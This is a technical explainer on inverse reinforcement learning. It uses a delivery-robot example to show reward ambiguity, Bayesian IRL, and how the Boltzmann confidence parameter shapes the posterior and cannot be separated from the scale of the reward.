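# Open questions in inverse reinforcement learning: the confidence parameter, changing environments and non-linear rewards

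## Inferring a reward from demonstrations, and the three open questions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The agent may be a person driving a car, an animal looking for food or a machine. IRL represents the agent's goal as a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number, and assumes that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores well under it.

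Writing down the reward function is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and many other things. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could state the right weights with any confidence. Showing someone how to drive is easier. Other researchers want the reward itself, for instance to model how animals learn or how an opponent plays poker. In AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, researchers have proposed IRL as a way for a machine to learn human preferences from human behaviour. A machine that inferred the wrong reward could then pursue the wrong goal very competently.

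### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

Most IRL methods describe the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process (Arora and Doshi, 2021, *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*). This has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability that a given action leads from one state to another), a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

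The example used throughout is a robot that carries a parcel from an entrance to a desk. Its situation is described by two yes/no features, "wheels wet" and "on carpet". The owner minds only wet wheels on carpet, which give a reward of −1 per step. Dry wheels on carpet and wet wheels on tiles both give 0. Delivering the parcel gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. The learner, the program that infers the reward, is given the value of a delivery but not the owner's ratings of the four combinations of features.

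Two routes lead from the tiled entrance to the desk. The short route is one step onto a carpet and a second step to the desk. The long route is two steps over tiles and a third to the desk. Wheels that are wet at the entrance stay wet all the way. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward that arrives after $t$ steps is multiplied by $0.9^t$.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly at random. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on, $V^\pi(s) = E[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t)]$. The optimal Q-value of an action is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards:

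$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s')$$

where $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. At the entrance the robot has two actions, and their optimal Q-values depend on the weather:

| Action at the entrance | Wheels dry | Wheels wet |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the carpet | 0.81 | −0.09 |
| Go round over the tiles | 0.729 | 0.729 |

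The delivery reward is worth 0.81 when discounted over two steps and 0.729 when discounted over three. On a wet day, crossing the carpet also brings a penalty of 1, which is 0.9 when discounted over one step. An owner who steers the robot well by hand will therefore cross the carpet on dry days and go round it on wet ones. A record of those choices is a set of demonstrations, and the literature calls the owner the expert.

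### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) reproduces his wording, in which the learner has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Given an expert's policy and a Markov decision process without a reward, the learner must find a reward under which that policy is optimal.

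For rewards that depend only on the state, they proved that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when

$$(P_E - P_a)(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

Here $P_E$ holds the transition probabilities under the expert's choices, $P_a$ holds those under action $a$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_E)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. So the condition requires that, in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the expert's action as under any other action.

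If $R = 0$, the left side is zero everywhere, so the inequality holds. With no rewards to gain or lose, all policies are equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour. Choi and Kim point out that infinitely many other rewards also satisfy the inequality.

In the robot example, many rewards fit the owner's behaviour even if the learner already knows what a delivery is worth. Suppose the penalty for a wet step on carpet is an unknown number $p$. On a wet day, crossing is worth $0.81 - 0.9p$ and going round is worth 0.729, so going round is better whenever $p$ exceeds 0.09. Penalties of 0.1, 1 and 1,000 all lead to the same behaviour in both kinds of weather, so the learner could not tell them apart by watching the owner for another year in the same building.

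Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding preferences. Among the rewards that pass the test, they looked for one that makes the expert's action beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that is small, with non-zero values in few states. They capped the size of the rewards and used an adjustable weight $\lambda$ to set how strongly to favor small ones. Linear programming solves the resulting problem efficiently.

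For the robot, the margin on wet days is $0.9p - 0.081$, and the program subtracts $\lambda p$ for the size of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 0.9, the program raises $p$ to the designer's cap. If $\lambda$ is above 0.9, it lowers $p$ to 0.09, the lowest value that the demonstrations allow. The owner's demonstrations are the same in both cases, so the designer's choice of $\lambda$ and the cap determines which single value the method returns.

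The ambiguity comes from the problem itself, not only from this method. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a theoretical study, treats the problem as fundamentally ambiguous and tries to measure how ambiguous it is. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces IRL as ill-posed, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still mentions the all-zero reward. Under added assumptions, richer evidence can remove most of the ambiguity. For example, if the expert's choices vary at random in a known way, demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to an added constant.

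### Recovering the reward, or just performing well

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the learner is used for. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) distinguishes two tasks. Reward learning aims to estimate the reward function as accurately as possible. Apprenticeship learning uses the demonstrations to find a good policy, and the reward is a means to that end.

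A learner can estimate the reward badly and still learn the right policy. Suppose it settles on a penalty of 0.1 when the true figure is 1. The estimate is too small by a factor of ten, but the resulting policy still crosses when dry and goes round when wet, just as the owner does. Arora and Doshi describe a measure suited to judging the policy, the inverse learning error, which is the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Here the error is zero because the two policies make the same choices.

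Abbeel and Ng aimed only to match the expert's performance. Their algorithm looks for a policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's, and they guarantee that such a policy does about as well as the expert under the unknown reward, provided the reward has the form they assume. They acknowledge that the algorithm may never find that reward. In one experiment, an author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, one of which was to hit as many other cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style, as far as one could tell by watching. The learned weights mostly made intuitive sense; those for the careful driver, for example, penalized collisions and driving off the road. But nobody had written down a true reward for these styles, so the weights could not be checked against one.

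If only performance matters, the learner could try to copy the expert's actions directly, without inferring a reward. Abbeel and Ng answer that blindly following a recorded path down a highway would not work, because the traffic is different each time. Ramachandran and Amir make the more general claim that a learner that knows the reward can compute a new policy when the environment changes. This is probably the best reason to prefer IRL to copying. It also makes the first task matter again, because a reward that is good enough for one building may not be good enough for the next.

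### Three questions the early papers left open

So far the owner has never made a mistake. Suppose instead that the owner goes round the carpet on nine of ten wet days and crosses it on the other. If we assume both choices are optimal, the two routes must be worth the same on a wet day, which requires a penalty of exactly 0.09. One lapse has narrowed the possible penalties from anything above 0.09 to a single value that is badly wrong. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the field, Ng and Russell knew that real experts fall short of the optimum and named this as an important problem for further research.

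Ramachandran and Amir allowed for mistakes by assuming that the expert picks an action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$, so that better actions are more likely but worse ones remain possible. The confidence parameter $\beta$ (their paper writes $\alpha$) represents how far the learner trusts the expert to choose well. If $\beta$ is high, the single crossing is strong evidence that the owner hardly minds wet carpet, but if it is low, the crossing may be a slip and the penalty may still be large. Their method does not determine the value of $\beta$, and they do not report the value they used in their experiments. In a footnote they concede that the probability of the evidence should also be conditioned on this parameter, but say it is simpler to treat it as just a parameter of the distribution. The open questions at the end of their paper do not include how far to trust the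 expert, or whether the demonstrations themselves can settle that.

They did pose the question about changing environments, as one of two open problems in their closing section. The first problem is whether background knowledge can supply more informative priors, meaning better starting assumptions about which rewards are likely. The second is how well IRL generalises, specifically how robust the reward or policy learned from the expert is when the learner's dynamics differ from the expert's. This second problem is in slight tension with their introduction, where they argue for IRL on the grounds that it lets the learner compute a new policy in a changed environment.

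The optimism goes back to Ng and Russell, who called the reward function, as opposed to the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Four years later, Abbeel and Ng repeated the phrase but described it as a presupposition on which the whole field of reinforcement learning rests. The claim is hard to fault when applied to the expert's true reward, but the learner has only one of the many rewards that fit the demonstrations.

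Suppose the robot is moved to a second building where the way round is one tile longer. Going round is now worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.656. With a learned penalty of 0.1, the wet crossing is worth $0.81 - 0.09 = 0.72$, so the robot crosses the carpet with wet wheels. Under the owner's reward, that trip is worth −0.09. The learned reward leads to the wrong route here, even though it fitted every demonstration in the first building and the learned policy had no error there.

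The remaining question arises because Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of state $s$ and $w$ holds one weight for each. Apart from the delivery reward, which the learner already knows, the robot's reward would have to be $w_1 \times \text{wet} + w_2 \times \text{carpet}$. Dry wheels on carpet do no harm, so $w_2 = 0$. Wet wheels on tiles do no harm either, so $w_1 = 0$. But then there is no penalty for wet wheels on carpet, the one thing the owner minds. No pair of weights works, however many demonstrations the owner gives, because the penalty depends on both features together.

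In their closing discussion, Abbeel and Ng acknowledge this limitation but call the assumption of a linear reward "fairly unrestrictive" if the set of features is rich enough. With a separate feature for each pair of state and action, the linear form can express any reward. But the number of demonstrations their guarantee requires grows slightly faster than the number of features. They name learning rewards that are non-linear in the features as an important problem, along with constructing and selecting features automatically. They also suggest an alternative algorithm that would work directly with how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. For the robot, adding a third feature, "wet wheels on carpet", would fix the linear form, but only a designer who already suspected what the owner minds would think to add it.

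## How the confidence parameter shapes the posterior over rewards

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to every candidate reward, rather than choosing a single penalty for wet wheels on carpet, and updates those probabilities after each of the owner's choices. The confidence parameter β controls how much each choice changes them.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The starting probabilities form the prior. Ramachandran and Amir mostly drew each state's reward independently from one distribution, chosen to reflect prior knowledge of the task. A uniform distribution between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ is suitable when only the range is known. A Gaussian or Laplacian distribution keeps most rewards near zero. In adventure games, situations that differ in one detail tend to have related rewards, so they used a prior that links neighbouring states. It gave clearly smaller reward errors than the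 independent priors.

The next ingredient is the probability of the expert's actions under each candidate reward. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's policy does not change over time, so each choice depends only on the current state. Their exponential rule, known as the Boltzmann model, then gives

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q^*(s,a;R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q^*(s,a';R))}$$

With two actions, the choice probabilities depend only on β and the gap between the actions' Q-values. On a wet day with a penalty of 1, going round is worth 0.819 more than crossing. Under the model, the owner goes round on 69% of wet days when β = 1 and on 98% when β = 5.

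Multiplying these probabilities over all the demonstrations $D$ gives the likelihood, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the prior into the posterior:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

β appears in the likelihood and nowhere in the prior. It is an assumption about how the owner's wishes turn into actions, and a learner can hold it fixed while changing its mind completely about what the wishes are.

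*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) justifies this formula by citing its record in explaining how people place bets and look at adverts, and a derivation by Ortega and Braun. They consider an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited energy for finding out which are good. The best such an agent can do is follow a Boltzmann policy, where β measures how much energy it has for this search.

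Strictly, the Boltzmann model obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a third option should not change the relative odds of two others, and this causes a problem. The same paper lists the problem as a drawback but describes it as a violation of the principle. Suppose the carpet and the tiles are equally good, so that each gets 50%. If the building gains a second, identical tiled corridor, the model gives each route a third, so carpet crossings fall from 50% to 33% even though the new corridor offers the owner nothing new. Despite this drawback, the Boltzmann model is one of the three that most IRL algorithms use, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The other two are a perfectly optimal expert and a "maximum causal entropy" expert, which takes its own randomness into account when planning.

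### The sum in the denominator

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put $1/Z$ in front of the exponential instead of writing out the sum over actions. They call $Z$ the appropriate normalising constant and drop it when they analyse their sampler. But the sum depends on the reward, so it is not constant when the learner compares rewards.

Leaving out the denominator can change which reward the posterior favours. In a simple example, an expert chooses between A and B ten times, with no later consequences, and picks A eight times. Under the first candidate reward, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. Under the second, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. Without the denominator, the first reward gets a weight of $e^{8\beta}$ and the second gets $e^{2\beta}$, so the first is favoured. Adding 1 to both values in the second reward makes A worth 1 and B worth 2. An expert with this reward would behave the same way,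 since B is still worth 1 more than A, but the reward's weight rises to $e^{12\beta}$. The second reward is then favoured by a factor of $e^{4\beta}$, even though the expert mostly chose A. With the sum over actions in the denominator, the added constant cancels and the odds are $e^{6\beta}$ in favour of the first reward in both cases.

The effect is larger in tasks that never end. Adding $c$ to the reward of every state raises every Q-value by $c/(1-\gamma)$, so with a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 0.1 per step adds 1 to each. After ten demonstrations at β = 1, this increases the weight without the denominator by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Under a uniform prior and for any β above zero, the most probable reward would then be $R_{\max}$ in every state whatever the expert did, and this constant reward is as uninformative as the all-zero one.

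*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) called the 2007 choice ad hoc and probably the weakest point of the approach. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead divided by the sum over actions, which has since become standard. When they ran the 2007 method with its original likelihood, the results depended mostly on the starting point, and sampling improved on it only slightly. They attributed the poor results to a restrictive prior, but the missing denominator could also have contributed.

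The corrected likelihood cannot detect the added constant at all. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for a known β, a Boltzmann expert's full policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change. One is potential shaping, which includes adding a constant. The other moves reward between the possible next states of an action without altering its average. (In the delivery task, which ends at the desk, a bonus for every step would matter, because the long route collects it more often.)

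### Eight choices out of ten

The same ten choices show what β does. Take the normalised likelihood, and suppose that before seeing any choices the learner considers the two rewards equally likely: one makes A better than B by 1, the other makes it worse by 1. Under the first reward, each choice of A has probability $e^\beta/(1+e^\beta)$ and each choice of B has probability $1/(1+e^\beta)$. Under the second reward these swap. Each A therefore multiplies the odds by $e^\beta$, each B divides them by $e^\beta$, and eight of one and two of the other leave

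$$\frac{P(\text{first} \mid D)}{P(\text{second} \mid D)} = e^{(8-2)\beta} = e^{6\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the first reward are 1.82 to 1, a probability of about 65%. With β = ln 4, or about 1.39, the odds are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ to 1, or about 99.98%. At β = ln 4, the first reward predicts that A is chosen 80% of the time, exactly the share the learner saw.

As the confidence parameter β approaches 0, every action becomes equally likely under every reward. The likelihood is then the same for all candidate rewards, so the posterior equals the prior however many demonstrations there are. As β grows without limit, the probability of a suboptimal action falls to 0. If the expert always acts optimally, the posterior becomes the prior restricted to rewards under which every observed action is optimal, with some reweighting where actions tie.

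A high β causes problems when the expert makes mistakes. In the example, raising β makes the learner nearly certain of the first reward over the second, although a perfect expert with either reward could not have chosen both A and B. Suppose the learner also considers a third reward, under which A and B are worth the same, and again starts with equal probabilities. At β = ln 4, the first reward has a posterior probability of 87%. At β = 5, the third reward has 96%, because such a reliable expert would be very unlikely to make two mistakes in ten choices if it preferred one option. If the gap in reward between A and B can take any value, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 4/\beta$, which shrinks as β rises. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes this general pattern, in which the assumed temperature sets the spread between the lowest and highest inferred rewards. Here the data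 constrain only the product of β and the gap, a trade-off discussed in the next section.

When β is high, a single mistake by the owner can reverse the learner's conclusion. Suppose the delivery robot's learner considers penalties of 0.1 and 1 equally likely, and β is 10. If the owner goes round on all ten wet days, the odds are about 660 to 1 in favour of a penalty of 1. If the owner crosses on one of those days, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of 0.1. The two penalties imply gaps of 0.009 and 0.819 between the routes, so changing one choice from going round to crossing multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by $e^{\beta \times 0.81}$, or about 3,300. At β = 1 that factor is only 2.2, and the learner still assigns 92% probability to a penalty of 1 after the crossing.

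### Sampling with PolicyWalk

With two or three candidates, a learner can compute the posterior by hand. A reward with a separate value for each of 100 states has 100 unknowns, and nobody can add up the posterior over all their combinations. Ramachandran and Amir draw samples from it instead, with an algorithm called PolicyWalk:

1. Pick a random reward on a grid of possible rewards and compute its optimal policy.
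2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards on the grid at random.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal under the new reward. If it is not, repair it, which usually takes only a few steps of policy iteration (a standard planning method).
4. If the new reward has a higher posterior probability, move to it. If its probability is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
5. Repeat from step 2.

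After enough steps, the walk visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm uses only the ratio in step 4, so the overall constant in Bayes' theorem cancels, but the sum over actions doesn't because it differs between the two rewards.

Theorem 4 of the 2007 paper shows that, with a uniform prior, $N$ states and rewards no larger than order $1/N$, PolicyWalk comes within an error $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps. That would make sampling practical even in large problems, but bounding the rewards this way has a drawback.

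The proof uses a lemma by Applegate and Kannan about random walks in an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length $2d$. The number of steps is at most of order

$$n^2 d^2 L^2 e^{2b} \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

where $L$ limits the slope of the log-posterior and $b$ limits how far it departs from being concave, that is, from having a single smooth hill. Each Q-value lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $N$ demonstrations this gives

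$$b = \frac{2\beta N R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

(The proof uses $N$ for both the number of states and the number of demonstrations.) If $R_{\max} = k/N$ for some constant $k$, the $N$ cancels and $b$ becomes $2\beta k/(1-\gamma)$. Since $d$ is of order $1/N$ and $L$ is of order $N$, the whole expression is of order $N^2$, as in the theorem.

But $b$ is also the full range of the log-likelihood, so the demonstrations can shift the odds between any two rewards by a factor of at most $e^b$. (With the sum over actions included, the exponent at most doubles.) This ceiling does not rise with $N$, but it can be high. With β and $k$ both 1, it is about 55 for a discount factor of 0.5 and about 485 million for 0.9. Still, more evidence does not accumulate in the usual way. In the A/B example, if the gap shrinks to $1/N$ while the expert makes $N$ choices, 80% of them A, the log-odds are $\beta \times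 0.6N \times 1/N = 0.6\beta$. At β = ln 4, the first reward therefore has a posterior probability of 70% whether the expert makes ten choices or ten thousand.

Ramachandran and Amir write that the bound is "not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. That is true of the policy for a given reward, but the rescaling does change which rewards are probable. Likelihoods depend on β times the Q-values, so dividing all rewards by $N$ at a fixed β has the same effect as dividing β by $N$. To restore the original evidence, the learner has to multiply β by $N$. Then $b$ becomes $2\beta k N/(1-\gamma)$, and the number of steps in the bound includes the factor

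$$e^{4\beta k N/(1-\gamma)}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and both β and $k$ equal to 1, each additional state multiplies the bound by $e^{40}$. Collecting far more than $N$ demonstrations instead of raising β makes the bound grow exponentially in the same way. The theorem therefore guarantees fast sampling only when the total evidence stays below a fixed limit, although an upper bound this large does not prove that PolicyWalk is slow.

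In practice PolicyWalk does become slow as problems grow, partly because it has to update a plan for each new reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the calculation round. Their algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\, E_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

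Calculating a reward from its Q-values takes one line, whereas calculating Q-values from a reward means solving a planning problem. ValueWalk also uses the slope of the posterior to choose its steps. In a grid with 9 states, its samples showed no significant difference from PolicyWalk's in any state's reward. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effective sample (one sample's worth of independent information), while PolicyWalk took 246. A version of PolicyWalk that also used the slope took 18 seconds, so using the slope and avoiding the planning problem both contributed to the speedup.

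*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents QVIRL, which fits a Gaussian approximation to the posterior over Q-values instead of sampling. QVIRL can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. On 100 small random grids, its 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL, an earlier approximate method that keeps only a single estimate of the Q-values. The simulated expert followed the Boltzmann model with β = 2, so the test measures how accurately QVIRL computes a posterior. It does not show that the intervals would be reliable for a human expert or with a badly chosen β.

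### The mean reward and the most probable reward

Once a learner has the posterior, it must still choose a policy. Theorem 3 of the 2007 paper shows that the policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward, so the learner can find it by solving for that one reward.

For a fixed policy $\pi$ with transition matrix $T^\pi$, the values of the states are $V^\pi = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}R$, which is linear in the reward. The average value of a policy over many rewards is therefore its value under the average reward. The loss from following $\pi$ is $V^*(R) - V^\pi(R)$, and the first term does not depend on $\pi$, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average value. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) still relies on this result.

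Ramachandran and Amir state it for every norm $p$ that one might use to combine the losses of different states, but their proof covers only $p = 1$, where the losses simply add up. For other norms the claim can fail. Suppose two rewards are equally likely and the robot can start at either of two doors, each with two routes:

| Route | Loss if the first reward is true | Loss if the second reward is true |
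|---|---|---|
| Door 1, left | 2 | 0 |
| Door 1, right | 0 | 2.2 |
| Door 2, left | 0 | 2 |
| Door 2, right | 2.2 | 0 |

Going left at both doors is best under the mean reward, with an average loss of 1 at each door. But if the owner cares about the worse of the two doors, that policy loses 2 whichever reward is true. Going right at door 1 and left at door 2 loses 0 under one reward and 2.2 under the other, for an average of 1.1.

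In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim argue against using the posterior mean as the reward estimate. Their example is a chain of five states with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise. The other returns to the left end. The first action is optimal in every state, and the expert always takes it in the demonstrations. Yet even with a prior centred on the true reward, the optimal policy for the posterior mean takes the wrong action at the left end. This happens because the mean averages over every reward with nonzero posterior probability, including those inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. The most probable reward, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, gave the right policy.

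This is consistent with Theorem 3, because the best policy on average may well differ from the expert's if the posterior leaves a real chance that the expert is wrong. The disagreement also depends on β. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a convex set, so any average of them is also in the set. Since the demonstrations in the chain cover every state, a high enough β would push nearly all of the posterior into the set for the expert's policy, and the posterior mean would be in that set too. A high β would have been right here because the expert in the chain was perfect.

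On larger grids with the true Gaussian prior, Choi and Kim found that the MAP policy lost less value than the policy from the mean in all four settings where they could run both. The losses were 0.16 against 2.21 in one setting and 0.77 against 0.90 in another. With a uniform prior, the MAP policy lost less value in three of the four settings and more in the other, and the MAP reward weights were further from the true weights in all four. MAP seems the safer choice for copying a good expert when the prior is informative, but it discards the uncertainty that is the main reason to use a Bayesian method.

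### What a learner does differently at another β

The robot crossed once in ten wet days, and this example shows how several outputs change together. The learner again starts by assigning equal probability to penalties of 0.1 and 1.

| β | Probability that the penalty is 1 | Mean penalty | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 92% | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
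| 15 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.05 |

As β rises, the posterior first narrows around the larger penalty, then widens as the single crossing begins to outweigh the nine other days, and finally narrows around the smaller penalty. So a narrow posterior does not show that the learner has picked a sensible β.

In the second building, where the way round is one tile longer, crossing with wet wheels gives a higher return only if the penalty is below about 0.17. At β = 10, the robot still goes round if it plans with the mean penalty, but crosses if it plans with the most probable penalty, 0.1, so the mean is the safer estimate here. At β = 15, it crosses even with the mean. Planning for bad cases protects the robot only if β leaves those cases enough probability. A cautious planner that maximises its average return in the worst 10% of cases goes round at β = 10, where a large penalty has a 17% chance. It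 crosses at β = 15, where that chance is 0.3% and hardly changes the average over the worst 10%.

Brown and Niekum (2017) measured this effect in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used the posterior to compute an upper bound on how much a learned policy loses compared with the optimal one, and fixed the size of the feature weights so that the loss had a definite scale. They tested the bounds in 200 grid worlds with a simulated expert that took a random action 20% of the time. With β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and still tighter than a worst-case bound. Earlier researchers had set β between 25 and 500 for good demonstrators. At β = 50, the bounds were even tighter but often too low, because the learner treated the random actions as deliberate. A user who relied on these bounds to decide whether a robot was ready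 would have approved some policies whose loss exceeded the bound.

Even with a suitable β, planning cautiously can lower the average return. In Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL experiments, planning for the worst tenth of the ValueWalk posterior raised the return in those cases from 59.9 to 62.1 but lowered the average return over the posterior from 112.1 to 107.7, on a scale where 100 is the best possible under the true reward. With QVIRL's own approximate posterior, the worst-tenth return rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, while the average fell from 106.4 to 89.6.

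β also affects which demonstration a learner should ask for next. Methods for active learning pick the starting state from which they expect an expert's actions to teach them most, or to reduce the risk of a bad policy most. With QVIRL's posterior, both kinds of choice clearly beat random requests in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. With AVRIL's overconfident posterior, learning on small grids stalled after ten requests.

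How much information a learner expects to gain from a choice depends on β. Before any A/B choices, with the two opposite rewards equally likely, one choice provides on average 0.002 bits at β = 0.1, 0.28 bits at β = ln 4 and 0.94 bits at β = 5. A full bit would identify the reward with certainty. In the robot's case, with β = 15, only about 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the penalty remain after ten wet days, so the learner would expect to learn almost nothing from watching the owner on an eleventh.

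## What demonstrations can reveal about the confidence parameter

A learner cannot estimate β together with an unknown reward from one expert's demonstrations, because strong preferences and careful choosing have the same effect on behaviour.

### The product of β and the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number $c$ multiplies every policy's value by $c$, so the best policy remains the best. It follows that $Q^*(s,a;cR) = c\,Q^*(s,a;R)$. Dividing β by $c$ then cancels the change:

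$$P(a \mid s, cR, \beta/c) = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{c}\, c\,Q^*(s,a;R)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\frac{\beta}{c}\, c\,Q^*(s,a';R)\right)} = P(a \mid s, R, \beta)$$

The likelihood of the demonstrations depends only on $\beta R$, the product of the confidence parameter and the reward. With two options, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) equal β times the gap in value. An expert who picks A over B 80% of the time has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. This could be a careful expert with β = 5 and a gap of 0.28, or a careless one with β = 0.5 and a gap of 2.8. More demonstrations only make the estimate of the product more precise. Watching the expert in other environments does not separate β from R either, because multiplying R by a constant $c$ and dividing β by $c$ leaves the product unchanged in every environment.

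*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows what a complete record of the policy would reveal if β were known. It would determine the advantage of each action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one. Since the best action has an advantage of 0,

$$\beta A^*(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s) - \ln \max_b \pi(b \mid s)$$

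A learner that knows β can divide by it. A learner that doesn't know β has only the left side as a whole.

The learner can choose a policy without knowing the scale of the reward. The scale matters when the learner has to weigh the inferred reward against something whose size is already fixed, such as the penalty for asking the owner a question.

### How a prior fixes the scale

A prior over rewards also has a fixed scale. Suppose each reward has an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The likelihood depends on β and $R$ only through $u = \beta R$, whose prior is Gaussian with standard deviation $\beta\sigma$. A learner that assumes β = 10 and σ = 1 therefore reaches the same posterior over $u$, and chooses the same policy, as one that assumes β = 1 and σ = 10. Once σ is set, fixing β amounts to choosing the scale of the prior on $u$.

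The learner could give β a prior too and let the data decide. Suppose the gap between A and B has a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, and the expert makes an unlimited number of choices, 80% of them A. The learner then knows that $u$ = ln 4, and the likelihood of β is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \exp\left(-\frac{(\ln 4)^2}{2\beta^2}\right)$$

The most likely value of β is 1.39, but 0.69 and 5 are each still about 44% as likely. With 100 independent gaps, the standard error would shrink to about 7% of β. Even then, a designer who doubled σ would halve the estimate.

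*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) mentions fitting β while averaging over the unknown rewards. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats β as unidentifiable without a calibration task, in which people pursue a reward that the learner already knows. The two positions are compatible because averaging over rewards gives an estimate of β, but the prior supplies its scale.

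### What β means after normalisation

Economists use the same formula, which they call the logit model, to study how people choose between products or means of transport. In *Note on the scale parameter*, Bierlaire writes μ for the confidence parameter and shows that choices identify only the product of μ and each coefficient of the utility function. Researchers commonly set μ to 1 and estimate the coefficients. Bierlaire points out that the parameter still exists even though the data do not identify it, which matters when someone applies the model in a specific context. The estimated coefficients depend partly on how consistently the original people chose, and other people may be more or less consistent.

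Another way to fix the scale is to set one coefficient in advance and estimate μ, as *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains. In the robot example, the fixed coefficient is the delivery reward, which is known to be 1. Suppose the owner crosses the carpet on 69% of dry days and goes round it on 90% of wet days. Crossing with dry wheels is worth 0.081 more than going round, whatever the penalty for wet carpet. The log-odds of crossing on dry days are 0.81, so β is $0.81 / 0.081 = 10$. The log-odds of going round on wet days are 2.2, so $10 \times (0.9p - 0.081) = 2.2$ and the penalty $p$ is about 0.33.

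This estimate of β is imprecise because the gap on dry days is so small. After a hundred dry days, a 95% interval would run from about 5 to 15, and in the previous section the difference between 10 and 15 was enough to change the robot's route. If the learner did not know the value of a delivery, it could still infer that the penalty for a wet step on carpet is a third of that value, and this ratio is all the robot needs to choose a route.

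Anchoring on one coefficient works only if the expert cares about the feature that coefficient weights. According to *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020), setting a coefficient to 1 or −1 for everyone also forces the intensity of preference to be the same across individuals. If one of two owners cares more about deliveries, but the learner assumes that a delivery is worth 1 to both, that owner will seem to choose more carefully.

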